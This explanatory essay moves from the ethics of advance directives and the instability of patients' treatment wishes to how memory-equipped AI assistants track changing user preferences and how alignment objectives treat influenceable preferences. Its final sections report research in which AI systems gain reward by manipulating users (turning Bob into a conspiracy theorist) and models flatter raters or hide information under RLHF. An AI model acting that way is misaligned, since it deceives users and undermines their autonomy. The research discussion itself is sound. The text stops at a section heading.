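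Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, with an update in 2020. German law makes ordinary advance directives binding, including in psychiatry, but does not explicitly provide for self-binding ones. The Dutch rules treat advance consent and advance refusal differently. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Dutch patients have been able to make binding refusals since 1995. But doctors can override the refusal if someone with a mental illness poses a risk of serious harm and meets the legal criteria for involuntary treatment.

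There is little evidence about the outcomes of self-binding directives. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed Dutch patients and professionals with experience of the directives, and Scholten and colleagues compared research of this kind in three European countries. Interviews can show what people hope for and fear, but not whether the directives prevent harm or shorten hospital stays.

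### Margo

A patient with advanced dementia won't recover and review decisions about their treatment. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, an Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had described. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, before her illness, she signed an advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. In it, she refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

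Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in things we do because we enjoy them, from critical interests, which are in things we think make our lives genuinely better, such as being close to our children or staying independent. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, illustrates experiential interests with a casual golfer, who doesn't think people who dislike golf are making a mistake. Margo's days satisfy her experiential interests. But she formed her critical interests when she could still think about her life as a whole, and she believed that years of dementia would make that life worse.

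Dworkin also argues from autonomy. Margo can no longer direct her life by her own values, so in his view her present wishes can't overrule a decision she made when she could. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* reports that he thinks ignoring her directive would be crueler than withholding antibiotics from her, even though she is cheerful.

Margo's directive expresses a now-for-then desire that didn't depend on her continuing to have it. She never withdrew it, because she lost the ability to reconsider. She is like Andy in this respect, since Asker thought that his last considered wish still counted after his stroke. But Margo would lose a life she enjoys if her directive were followed, whereas Andy loses nothing if his family recites the poem he chose.

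Under Bykvist's diagonalism, we can accept part of Dworkin's view without denying that Margo is doing well now, because her earlier horror of dementia could still make her life as a whole less good. But diagonalism doesn't specify how much weight that attitude has, so it doesn't settle what the doctors should do.

### The present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that an incompetent patient's interests depend on the physical and mental capacities the patient has now. Margo can enjoy painting and suffer from breathlessness, but she can't care whether her life has the shape she once wanted. This view is close to concurrentism, which implies that satisfying Margo's old desire can't benefit her once she has lost it.

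Dresser also doubts that people who sign such directives know enough about what they are refusing. Healthy people often expect an illness to feel worse than it does, and signers don't have to learn what living with dementia is like. She adds that if few psychological connections remain between the signer and the patient, it isn't clear why the signer should decide the patient's fate. This idea supported the wife's loyalty to the young Russian, but here it counts against the earlier self, because if Margo is a different person from the woman who signed, that woman was refusing treatment on someone else's behalf.

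However, it is hard to believe that past values count for nothing. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian develops dementia and will happily eat whatever is on her plate. Many people would think her nurses should still not give her meat, even if it would do her no harm and she would never know.

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, rejects two of Dworkin's premises, that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. In her view, a person can value something without grasping her whole life, as long as she thinks it is worth caring about and that it would be a mistake to stop. A retired nurse who can't remember breakfast may still insist on comforting other residents, and feel ashamed after being sharp with one of them. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a similar patient, who has lost much of her memory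 and any sense of her life as a whole but still cares deeply about certain things, and not merely because she enjoys them.

Jaworska thinks such patients' present values deserve respect even if they need help to act on them. The nurse's carers can do the planning she no longer can. This is a good reply to Dworkin about many people with dementia, but it settles Margo's case only if her painting and reading are more to her than pleasant ways to spend the day.

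*Remaining True to Ourselves* describes a stronger view, on which it is inappropriate to appeal to a patient's former values until she can no longer value anything. The nurse's directive would have no force while she still cared about the other residents, but would regain it once she lost the capacity to value anything. We also shouldn't assume that a patient has given up all her former values. An atheist who joins in the hymns because she likes the tunes may have forgotten her objections to religion without changing her mind about it.

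Dworkin's view is most convincing about patients who no longer take pleasure or interest in anything, because their directives don't conflict with anything they care about now. Dresser's view is more convincing in Margo's case, because antibiotics are a light burden and withholding them would deprive her of days she would enjoy.

### How stable treatment wishes are

The reliability of early wishes matters more because other options are limited. Gilbert (2026) notes in *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* that medical aid in dying recently became legal in New York and Illinois, but that people who want to use it to avoid late-stage dementia don't qualify.

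Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, point out that policies promoting advance directives implicitly assume that people's wishes are stable. Earlier reviews supported this assumption, but those reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart, according to Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. Their review covers 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of these studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

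This probably overstates the problem. The reviewers counted any change, even if the patient later changed back, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with a rise of 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answers, while length of follow-up made no significant difference. That looks more like fluctuation than a steady drift away from old wishes. If patients had a 10% chance of changing their answer each time they were asked again, 10% would have changed at least once after one repeat and 47% after six.

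Individual studies give a more moderate picture. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* asked 104 patients to choose between life-prolonging care and comfort care. After a month, 81% gave the same answer, and 68% never changed during a follow-up of up to three months. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, the importance frail older people placed on extending life was stable over about six months in only 61% of them, while the importance they placed on being comfortable was stable in 86%. Directives often deal with the wish to extend life, which is the less stable of the two.

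It is hard to predict whose preferences will change. None of the nine studies that examined age found an effect, nor did any that examined gender. Patients without a clear initial preference about where to die were the most likely to change their minds. The direction of change also varied. In single studies, patients who felt hopeless moved towards quality of life, those who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards aggressive treatment, and those recently in hospital moved towards wanting to die at home. Doctors therefore can't correct an old directive by assuming that its author would now want either more or less treatment.

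Murali and colleagues conclude that care planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on recorded wishes. This is sensible for someone with heart failure who will probably still be able to speak then, but Margo won't be able to decide. Doctors could ask someone like her the same questions every year while she is competent. Five consistent answers would be better evidence of a settled wish than a single signed directive.

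### What relatives know

Most people leave no directive, and those who do often fail to foresee their actual situation, so relatives have to choose. Under the standard of substituted judgment, they should decide as the patient would if able. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

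Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates' predictions were wrong in about a third of cases, and Earp and colleagues say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when the best treatment is medically unclear. Surrogates' own values may be part of the reason. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence the treatment they recommended.

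Some of these errors occur because patients' own answers vary over time. In the cancer study, a husband who remembered exactly what his wife had said a month earlier would have predicted her current answers correctly only 81% of the time.

### Predicting a patient's wishes

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would infer a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this would ignore the patient's own reasons. Earp's group, which includes Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised version, a large language model trained further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much say the family should have, and how strongly the patient felt about each.

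So far, researchers have tested only simpler systems on medical choices. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. The models learned from survey answers and other records, not from anyone's personal writing. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues were still working on their own prototype.

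A researcher planning a test on real patients at a hospital in Seattle told Ars Technica that he could check a prediction only if the patient survived and later confirmed it. Patients who recover may not be typical, and their illness may have changed what they want.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's messages contain clear evidence of their wishes, people should read the messages, and if there is no such evidence, the model will only produce something plausible. This argument is a good reason to make any such model show the passages it relied on. But nobody can read forty years of email in the hours before an urgent decision, so a model that found the relevant message would still be useful.

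### Which years should the model learn from?

Earp's group wants to use a model to predict the preferences people had when they were last autonomous. They would honour a person's request to leave out social media posts from more than a decade ago that no longer reflect their values. They think the model would have an advantage over old directives because it could learn from what someone wrote in the past few weeks or months.

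Recent writing is a good guide for the young woman with the cardiac arrest, who was competent until the morning she collapsed. Dementia has no such clear starting point, so a patient's last year of messages may already reflect the illness. But a model that gave every message equal weight would learn mostly from a woman's younger self if she wrote 20,000 messages in her twenties and thirties and only 2,000 in her sixties. The developers could give recent text more weight in training, but they would then have to decide how much each period should count, as in Pettigrew's average.

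Bishop objects that these systems project static data forward and can't allow for experiences that transform a person. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on fixed memories of past conversations. That is a fair defence of using the model instead of relatives, but both are still likely to miss a recent change.

Aiming at a patient's last autonomous preferences also means siding with Dworkin against Dresser. The group allows that a patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right, but even a perfect prediction of what Margo used to want wouldn't settle whether her doctors should follow it.

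Earp's group gives the example of a model that cites an email from June 1990, in which a man called John said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. They call this statement a relevant but not decisive reason. If John had a stroke today, the email would be thirty-six years old. He may have held the same view ever since, or abandoned it years ago without telling anyone. People rarely write to confirm that they still hold an old view, so the absence of any later message is weak evidence either way.

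## How assistants with memory handle preferences that have changed

An AI assistant that remembers its users builds up a record like John's emails, and within months some of it is out of date. Suppose someone tells an assistant in March that they are vegetarian, and in October they order fish. If they have given up vegetarianism, the note from March is a stale preference, one the assistant has stored but the user no longer holds. But one order doesn't prove they have given it up, because the fish may be for a guest, or the user may have lapsed and intend to go back to being vegetarian tomorrow.

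### What assistants store about a user

The developer's software saves text about the user and adds some of it to what the assistant's language model reads in later conversations. Talking to the assistant doesn't normally change the model itself. The software may add a whole file every time, or search a larger store for passages close in meaning to the new message, a method developers call retrieval-augmented generation.

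ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of separate notes, called saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, acknowledges that these notes tend to go out of date. The newer system runs in the background, reads past chats and keeps rewriting a broader summary of the user. For example, it puts "You're going to Singapore in July" into the past tense once the trip is over. The software can make this change without hearing from the user because a trip, unlike a diet, has an end date.

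Claude saves its memory as short files on separate topics and updates them during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive matters such as health or religious beliefs. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude will remember only if the user allows it. If a user is vegetarian for religious or medical reasons, Claude might therefore have no note about it that could become outdated.

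Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of an instruction users might save. Gemini can also draw on other Google services that the user connects. In March 2026, this feature covered Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history, and Google was gradually releasing it to paying adults in the United States. With Gmail connected, Gemini could find the receipt for the fish even if the user never mentioned it.

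Users can inspect and correct much of what these assistants remember. Claude's settings list every topic it remembers, and users can read, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT shows a summary that users can correct, and it may list, below an answer, the sources it used. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that either the summary or the list of sources may be incomplete.

Deleting a stored preference is usually harder than correcting it by telling the assistant, for example, "I eat fish now." In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring a subject up less often but leaves the source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the note, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. Deleting a chat with Claude doesn't delete the memories Claude made from it. Gemini users have to delete the relevant chats and disconnect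 the app that contains the information. The effect of a correction depends on what the software does with the old note.

OpenAI's own tests don't show how well ChatGPT handles preferences that have changed. In one of them, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, and the evaluators check whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian food. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time in 2026, up from 55.3% the year before. An assistant could do well on such a test without ever updating a preference. ChatGPT's score on a separate test of whether answers allow for the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, but OpenAI illustrates that test with birthdays and trips rather than changes of taste.

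### When the user announces the change

In the simplest case, the user states the change outright, for example by saying in October that they have started eating fish. The software has to recognise that this statement and the one from March are about the same preference, and then decide which to use.

*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes a system that handles changed preferences with labelled slots. A language model assigns each fact to a slot such as "user, diet". A clear new statement switches off the old one in the same slot. If the new remark is tentative, such as "I'm thinking about eating fish", the system keeps both it and the earlier statement.

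The system also lets facts fade at different rates, depending on which of eleven categories they are in. Facts about a person's identity have a half-life of 19 days, and preferences and habits have one of 6 days. After thirty days, a fact about identity keeps about a third of its original weight and a preference about 3%, before the system adjusts for how often it has used them. A user's vegetarianism would therefore fade much faster if the model filed it under habit rather than identity. Letting identity fade more slowly fits the evidence that people's most important values tend to be their most stable, but the model's sorting may not match the user's own view of which preferences are important.

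Mullick and Tüzün tested the system on 516 questions about 40 invented people, whose conversations covered 18 simulated months. It retrieved good enough facts to pass on 76.9% of the questions, compared with 61% for Mem0, another memory system. The gap between the two systems was different when a language model had to answer using only the retrieved facts.

| | Fortunate Recall | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
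| Correct answers | 31.2% | 18.6% |
| Answers containing invented claims | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Declined to answer | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. That is a reasonable tradeoff if the assistant can ask "Do you eat fish?", but it would be a nuisance if the assistant is supposed to order dinner by itself.

The slots also cause errors. On BEAM, a test built by other researchers, the full system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly and Mem0 answered 92, but the same system answered 135 with its replacement and fading rules turned off. The rules did the most harm on the 70 questions about updated facts, where the system got 33 right with them and 43 without. Mullick and Tüzün traced most of these losses to slots that were too broad, so that a new statement switched off a fact that was still true. If "diet" covers both eating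 fish and avoiding gluten, a remark about fish could erase the warning about gluten, which for someone with an allergy is far worse than getting an unwanted vegetarian recipe.

The system also detected only 19 of 40 scripted retractions, in which people took back something they had said. It cleanly removed the retracted information from the stored facts in just 2 cases.

Overwriting the old note would prevent a conflict with the new one, but it would also destroy information the user may still need. In November, they might ask what they were eating in spring, when a blood test showed they were low in iron. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, included 100 questions about the past in a test of several memory systems. A system that rewrote notes in place answered only 42 correctly, while nearly all the systems that kept the old notes answered at least 95 correctly. The note from March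 was true when the user made it, so the software should give it an end date instead of treating it as an error.

### When the user doesn't announce it

People rarely tell an assistant that one of their preferences has lapsed. A user whose assistant has stored that they don't eat fish may just ask how long to grill mackerel for dinner. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, because the new message makes an old memory invalid without openly contradicting it.

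They distinguish conflicts within one attribute from conflicts that spread from one attribute to another. The mackerel and the note from March conflict within one attribute, the user's diet. A conflict spreads when, for example, a user who cycles to work mentions having broken a leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting bicycle routes, even though the user said nothing about commuting.

STALE contains 400 such conflicts, which Chao and colleagues buried in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They asked three questions about each one. For the fish-eater, the questions would be roughly these:

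- Is the user still vegetarian?
- Since the user is vegetarian, which meat substitutes should they buy?
- What should I cook this week?

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. None of the five existing memory systems scored above 17.8%, although they all used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Chao and colleagues also built a fix called CUPMem, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

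| | Asked directly | Question assumes the old state | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, spreading conflict | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, same attribute | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, spreading conflict | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini could usually tell that a memory was out of date when asked about it, but it often answered as if the memory were still true when a misleading question assumed that it was. The memory systems also had more trouble using new information than finding it. LightMem, the best of the five, retrieved the newer evidence in 77.5% of the cases with a misleading question, but answered 99% of those cases wrongly. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old memory it conflicted with, but marked only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update.

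CUPMem does this when the new message arrives instead of waiting for a question. A language model reviews the related memories and decides whether to keep each one, retire it, replace it or mark the matter as unknown. It also looks for effects on other parts of the user's life. "Unknown" seems the right label after a single fish order, which casts doubt on the vegetarian note without showing what should replace it. CUPMem did much worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so a user who just asks what to cook this week might still get vegetarian recipes based on the old note.

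The questions that assume the old state test an assistant more fairly on facts than on preferences. Someone with a broken leg isn't cycling to work, even if a later question assumes they are. But if a user eats mackerel on Monday and writes on Friday, "As I'm vegetarian, what should I cook?", Friday's message is the more recent evidence. They may have gone back to vegetarianism, or they may call themselves vegetarian and eat fish occasionally. An assistant that corrected them would be overruling the person most likely to know their current preferences.

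### When a preference holds in only one setting

Suppose an assistant's note from March says that a user prefers vegetarian food, and in October the user orders fish. The preference may not have changed, since the user might cook vegetarian food at home and have ordered the fish for a client. An assistant that treated the order as a change of diet would discard a preference the user still has, while one that applied the note to every order would choose vegetarian food for the client.

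Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) built *BenchPreS* to test whether models can avoid applying a user's preference when it doesn't suit the occasion. They gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users, each with five style preferences, such as a liking for jokes or emojis. The models then wrote formal messages in 39 situations, for example to a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences belonged in which messages, leaving out borderline cases and producing 1,950 judgements.

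The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have held back. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could repeat every relevant preference when asked, so forgetting wasn't the cause. The models best at applying suitable preferences also tended to apply unsuitable ones. Models applied more of both kinds when they were allowed to reason at length before answering.

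Telling the assistants to use only suitable preferences made them misapply preferences much less often. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misapplied preferences fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable ones fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 41.0% to 21.5%, but its use of suitable preferences fell by less than one percentage point. This fix takes the least effort of any in these studies, though it may not work as well outside formal letters, where it is less obvious which preferences are suitable.

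*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a more demanding test that combines different settings with change over time. An assistant deals with four simulated users in 99 sessions over four months. The users are based on disguised characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American *The Office*. Each user has 14 kinds of preference about how they like to be helped, such as how much explanation they want, and these can differ between work and private life. Five of each user's preferences change during the four months, each after an action by the assistant has an unwelcome result. Except in those five scripted events, users reveal their preferences only through their reactions.

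Li and colleagues tried four memory systems with four language models. Without any memory, the models chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely better than the 45.2% expected from guessing. Three of the systems searched for relevant passages and did no better. The fourth kept a running file of notes that the models read in full, and with it they chose correctly 59.2% of the time.

The searches failed because they looked for messages on the same subject. If a user asks for help with a report, a search finds earlier reports, not the complaint about unwanted reminders that the user made while discussing something else. In a sample of cases, the searches found a useful preference 7 times out of 334, whereas the file contained one in 60 of 111 cases. A note that the user is vegetarian is easier to find when the user asks for a recipe, since both are about food, but a search might miss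 it when the user asks for help planning a leaving party.

When a preference changed, the file system was right both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for models without memory. An assistant that always does the same thing can never pass this test, even if its habit suits the user half the time. Models that were told the current preference passed 98.3% of the time.

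However, the file system was worse than no memory at keeping work and private life apart. It got both settings right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. In one example, a user asked in a private conversation to deal with one task at a time, and the assistant then applied that preference at work too. Anthropic's separate memory for each project should reduce such errors, but only if users put their conversations in the right projects.

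### Conclusions that outlive their source

An assistant may store conclusions it has drawn from a preference as well as the preference itself. In March, it might have concluded from the note "vegetarian" that the user needs plant sources of iron, and set up a weekly order of lentils. Replacing the original note in October doesn't automatically change the conclusion or the order.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the harm of leaving outdated conclusions in memory. They gave language models facts about an invented supply chain, some of them false, and let the models store conclusions drawn from them. Later, they corrected the false facts. On 462 questions, the models were right 90.7% of the time when an outdated conclusion remained in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. Accuracy was 99.1% when they replaced it with an irrelevant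 statement, so the harm came from the outdated content rather than the extra sentence.

Wang and colleagues built PACMI to prevent this by recording which memories depend on which. When a new note replaces the vegetarian one, PACMI would mark the conclusion about iron for checking and keep the lentil order only as a record of the past. In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, it answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

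Most of this advantage came from a check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Without the check and the correction that goes with it, errors on the 100 such questions rose from 3 to 50. Without tracing the dependent memories, errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance. Each case had only six old memories, so the model could usually see the new fact anyway. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between memories, whereas a real assistant would have to work them out from conversation.

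Once the memory contains any replaced fact, the check requires an extra call to a language model for every question, even those unrelated to that fact. In this test, PACMI made 400 extra calls, while the alternatives made 100 or none. Someone who asks many questions would need more extra calls than someone who asks few but whose preferences change often.

Discarding every conclusion that depends on an old preference would go too far. If the assistant concluded in March that the user shouldn't go to a steakhouse, that may still be true if the user now eats fish but not meat. It may also have ruled out an oyster bar because of both the diet and a shellfish allergy, and the allergy is still a reason to avoid it. Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the conclusions connected to a corrected fact needed repair. They had a language model record only the memories that supported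 each conclusion. These records included about half of the connections in the longest chains of reasoning, but were enough to find 95–100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. In live runs, recording only the necessary support reduced recalculation by 44–57%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The supply-chain details were wrong from the start, though, and had a definite correct version. When a user's preference changes, the old conclusion may have been right for months, and it may be unclear how much of it the user would still accept.

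### The latest preference as the right answer

BenchPreS has no timeline. The other tests generally treat the most recent evidence about the user as correct. This is clearly right for facts such as where someone lives. For preferences, it amounts to taking a contested position on which self's desires count. That position fits concurrentism, since on that view a user who wants fish tonight doesn't benefit from a vegetarian dinner they no longer want, but it fits less well with views on which an earlier desire can still count.

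Suppose the user had written in March, "I'm giving up fish for good. If I start ordering it again, remind me why." Like the Russian landowner's wish to give away his estates, this desire about the future doesn't depend on the user continuing to have it. None of the nine kinds of question in Mullick and Tüzün's test is about an instruction meant to survive a change of mind. An evaluator might think that an assistant that gave the reminder had failed to update its memory. Whether it should give the reminder depends on what assistants ought to aim at, which a test of memory can't settle.

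The tests also make changes in preference simpler than they usually are. In MemPABench, each changing preference changes only once. When researchers followed the treatment wishes of seriously ill patients, the patients often changed their answers and sometimes changed them back. If a user eats fish every few weeks, a system that switches its note between "vegetarian" and "eats fish" would only ever describe their last meal. A better note would record that they mostly avoid fish.

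None of these tests requires a system to predict what a user will want later. Fortunate Recall comes closest, because it gives deadlines more weight as they approach, but the user has already mentioned those dates, so this doesn't involve predicting a new desire. Its half-lives are also predictions in a sense, since they imply that a habit will probably matter less in a month, but they don't indicate what will replace it. The system could therefore trust the vegetarian note less by October, but it couldn't have predicted that the user would want fish.

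Researchers could test such predictions by having people rate their preferences several times and forecast their own later ratings. An assistant could make the same forecasts from the early ratings, and the researchers could check whether its forecasts were more accurate than people's own, or than assuming that nothing would change.

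## What an assistant should aim at when it expects the user to change

An assistant could know everything a user has wanted and still not know which of those desires to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant could hold her to the first request or obey the second. It could also change what she wants by soothing her worries about her health. She might then eat badly and feel satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

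### A model of a user who can change

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores each step and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The standard mathematical model has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

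- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of mind of the person, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step

The scores are like the entries in Bykvist's attitude matrix, except that the AI's actions help determine which states of mind the person will be in. To find the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, a developer needs a formula that turns a whole history into one number. To write that formula, the developer has to decide which state of mind should score each step.

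In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If the AI shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when it stops.

| | Show theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI has to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, based on what he wants at that step. Over three steps, doing nothing scores a total of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. Under this objective, the AI should turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he doesn't want this beforehand.

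### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can prevent the person from changing |
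| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
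| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward is close to Bykvist's diagonal. An assistant that aimed at it would have a reason to behave like the billionaire in Heathwood's Brand-New Life, who replaces a person's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time already have roughly this objective.

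They compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's finished responses and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. A model can do well by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. In Bob's case, influence is worthwhile even over a single step, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100.

Initial reward can give an AI a reason to influence people, even though it ignores their later preferences. If the developers first measured Bob's preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist, the AI should, by this objective, keep him one and draw him back if he ever recovered. The objective can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a lost ambition to describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once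 he was one. An assistant that served only his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

Natural shifts reward, which uses the scores Derek would have had without the AI, has the same result. Left alone, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so those scores favour pushing him into poetry.

The myopic objective is supposed to stop the AI from planning to change people. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. But planning further ahead also lets a system benefit from slower kinds of influence, as happened with Bob, so no planning period is safe in every case.

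ParetoUD, their own proposal, accepts a policy only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it excludes any for which the person would rate another higher in at least one state of mind and lower in none. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. In his two states of mind, Bob disagrees with himself about everything the AI could do, so only inaction passes.

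The paper's most important argument uses a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she favours being nudged even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. A formula that depends only on the scores and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

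This shows only that the right answer about Bob or Diana depends on facts missing from the numbers, such as whether the AI misled the person and whether they had agreed to be influenced. Diana may have installed the trainer because she knows what she is like when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a preference about being influenced.

They compare their approach with training methods from 2024 and earlier, and their examples are small and invented. They also leave out the kind of average that Pettigrew proposes. If each of Bob's selves rated the whole three-step history and we averaged the ratings with equal weights, showing him theories would score 100 and doing nothing would score 30. An average therefore doesn't protect the user if the assistant can create easily pleased selves to include in it.

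### Roles and limits instead of a single score

Later in 2024, Carroll also co-wrote a broader criticism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences change too much over time and between contexts to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. It argues that the assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

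Aiming at Alice's better-informed preferences would help if she had ordered fast food because she wrongly thought her illness was cured, but not if she understands the risks and now cares more about enjoying her meals.

Standards for a role can take account of how a preference changed, as the comparison of Bob with Diana requires. For example, they could forbid an assistant to frighten Alice into keeping her diet but allow it to mention her earlier request. The people negotiating the standards would still have to answer the original question of whether a good assistant refuses to order the food.

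Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply to Carroll's group more directly. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. In their framework, an assistant tries to improve the user's well-being, which it can only estimate, within limits on how it may change the user. They propose five:

- It should not create lasting conflict between the user's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
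- The user should be able to endorse the course of events when looking back from the end.
- Changes in the user's preferences should stay within limits on both their total size and their speed.
- It should not make the user's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what the user wants, the more it should preserve the user's options.

The second limit alone would have the same fault as final reward, because an assistant could satisfy it by persuading the user to approve. The third and fourth limits restrict how the assistant can win that approval. To apply the third, developers compare how the user's preferences develop with the assistant to how they would have developed under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, since a student who learned nothing would be a poor standard.

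But whether an AI counts as influencing its user depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with a pushy human trainer, an AI that nagged Diana every hour might hardly count as influencing her. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the size of each limit and the way of measuring preferences to future research. Their list is useful for finding faults in a proposed assistant, but it isn't yet specific enough to guide building one.

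### Telling a change of mind from noise

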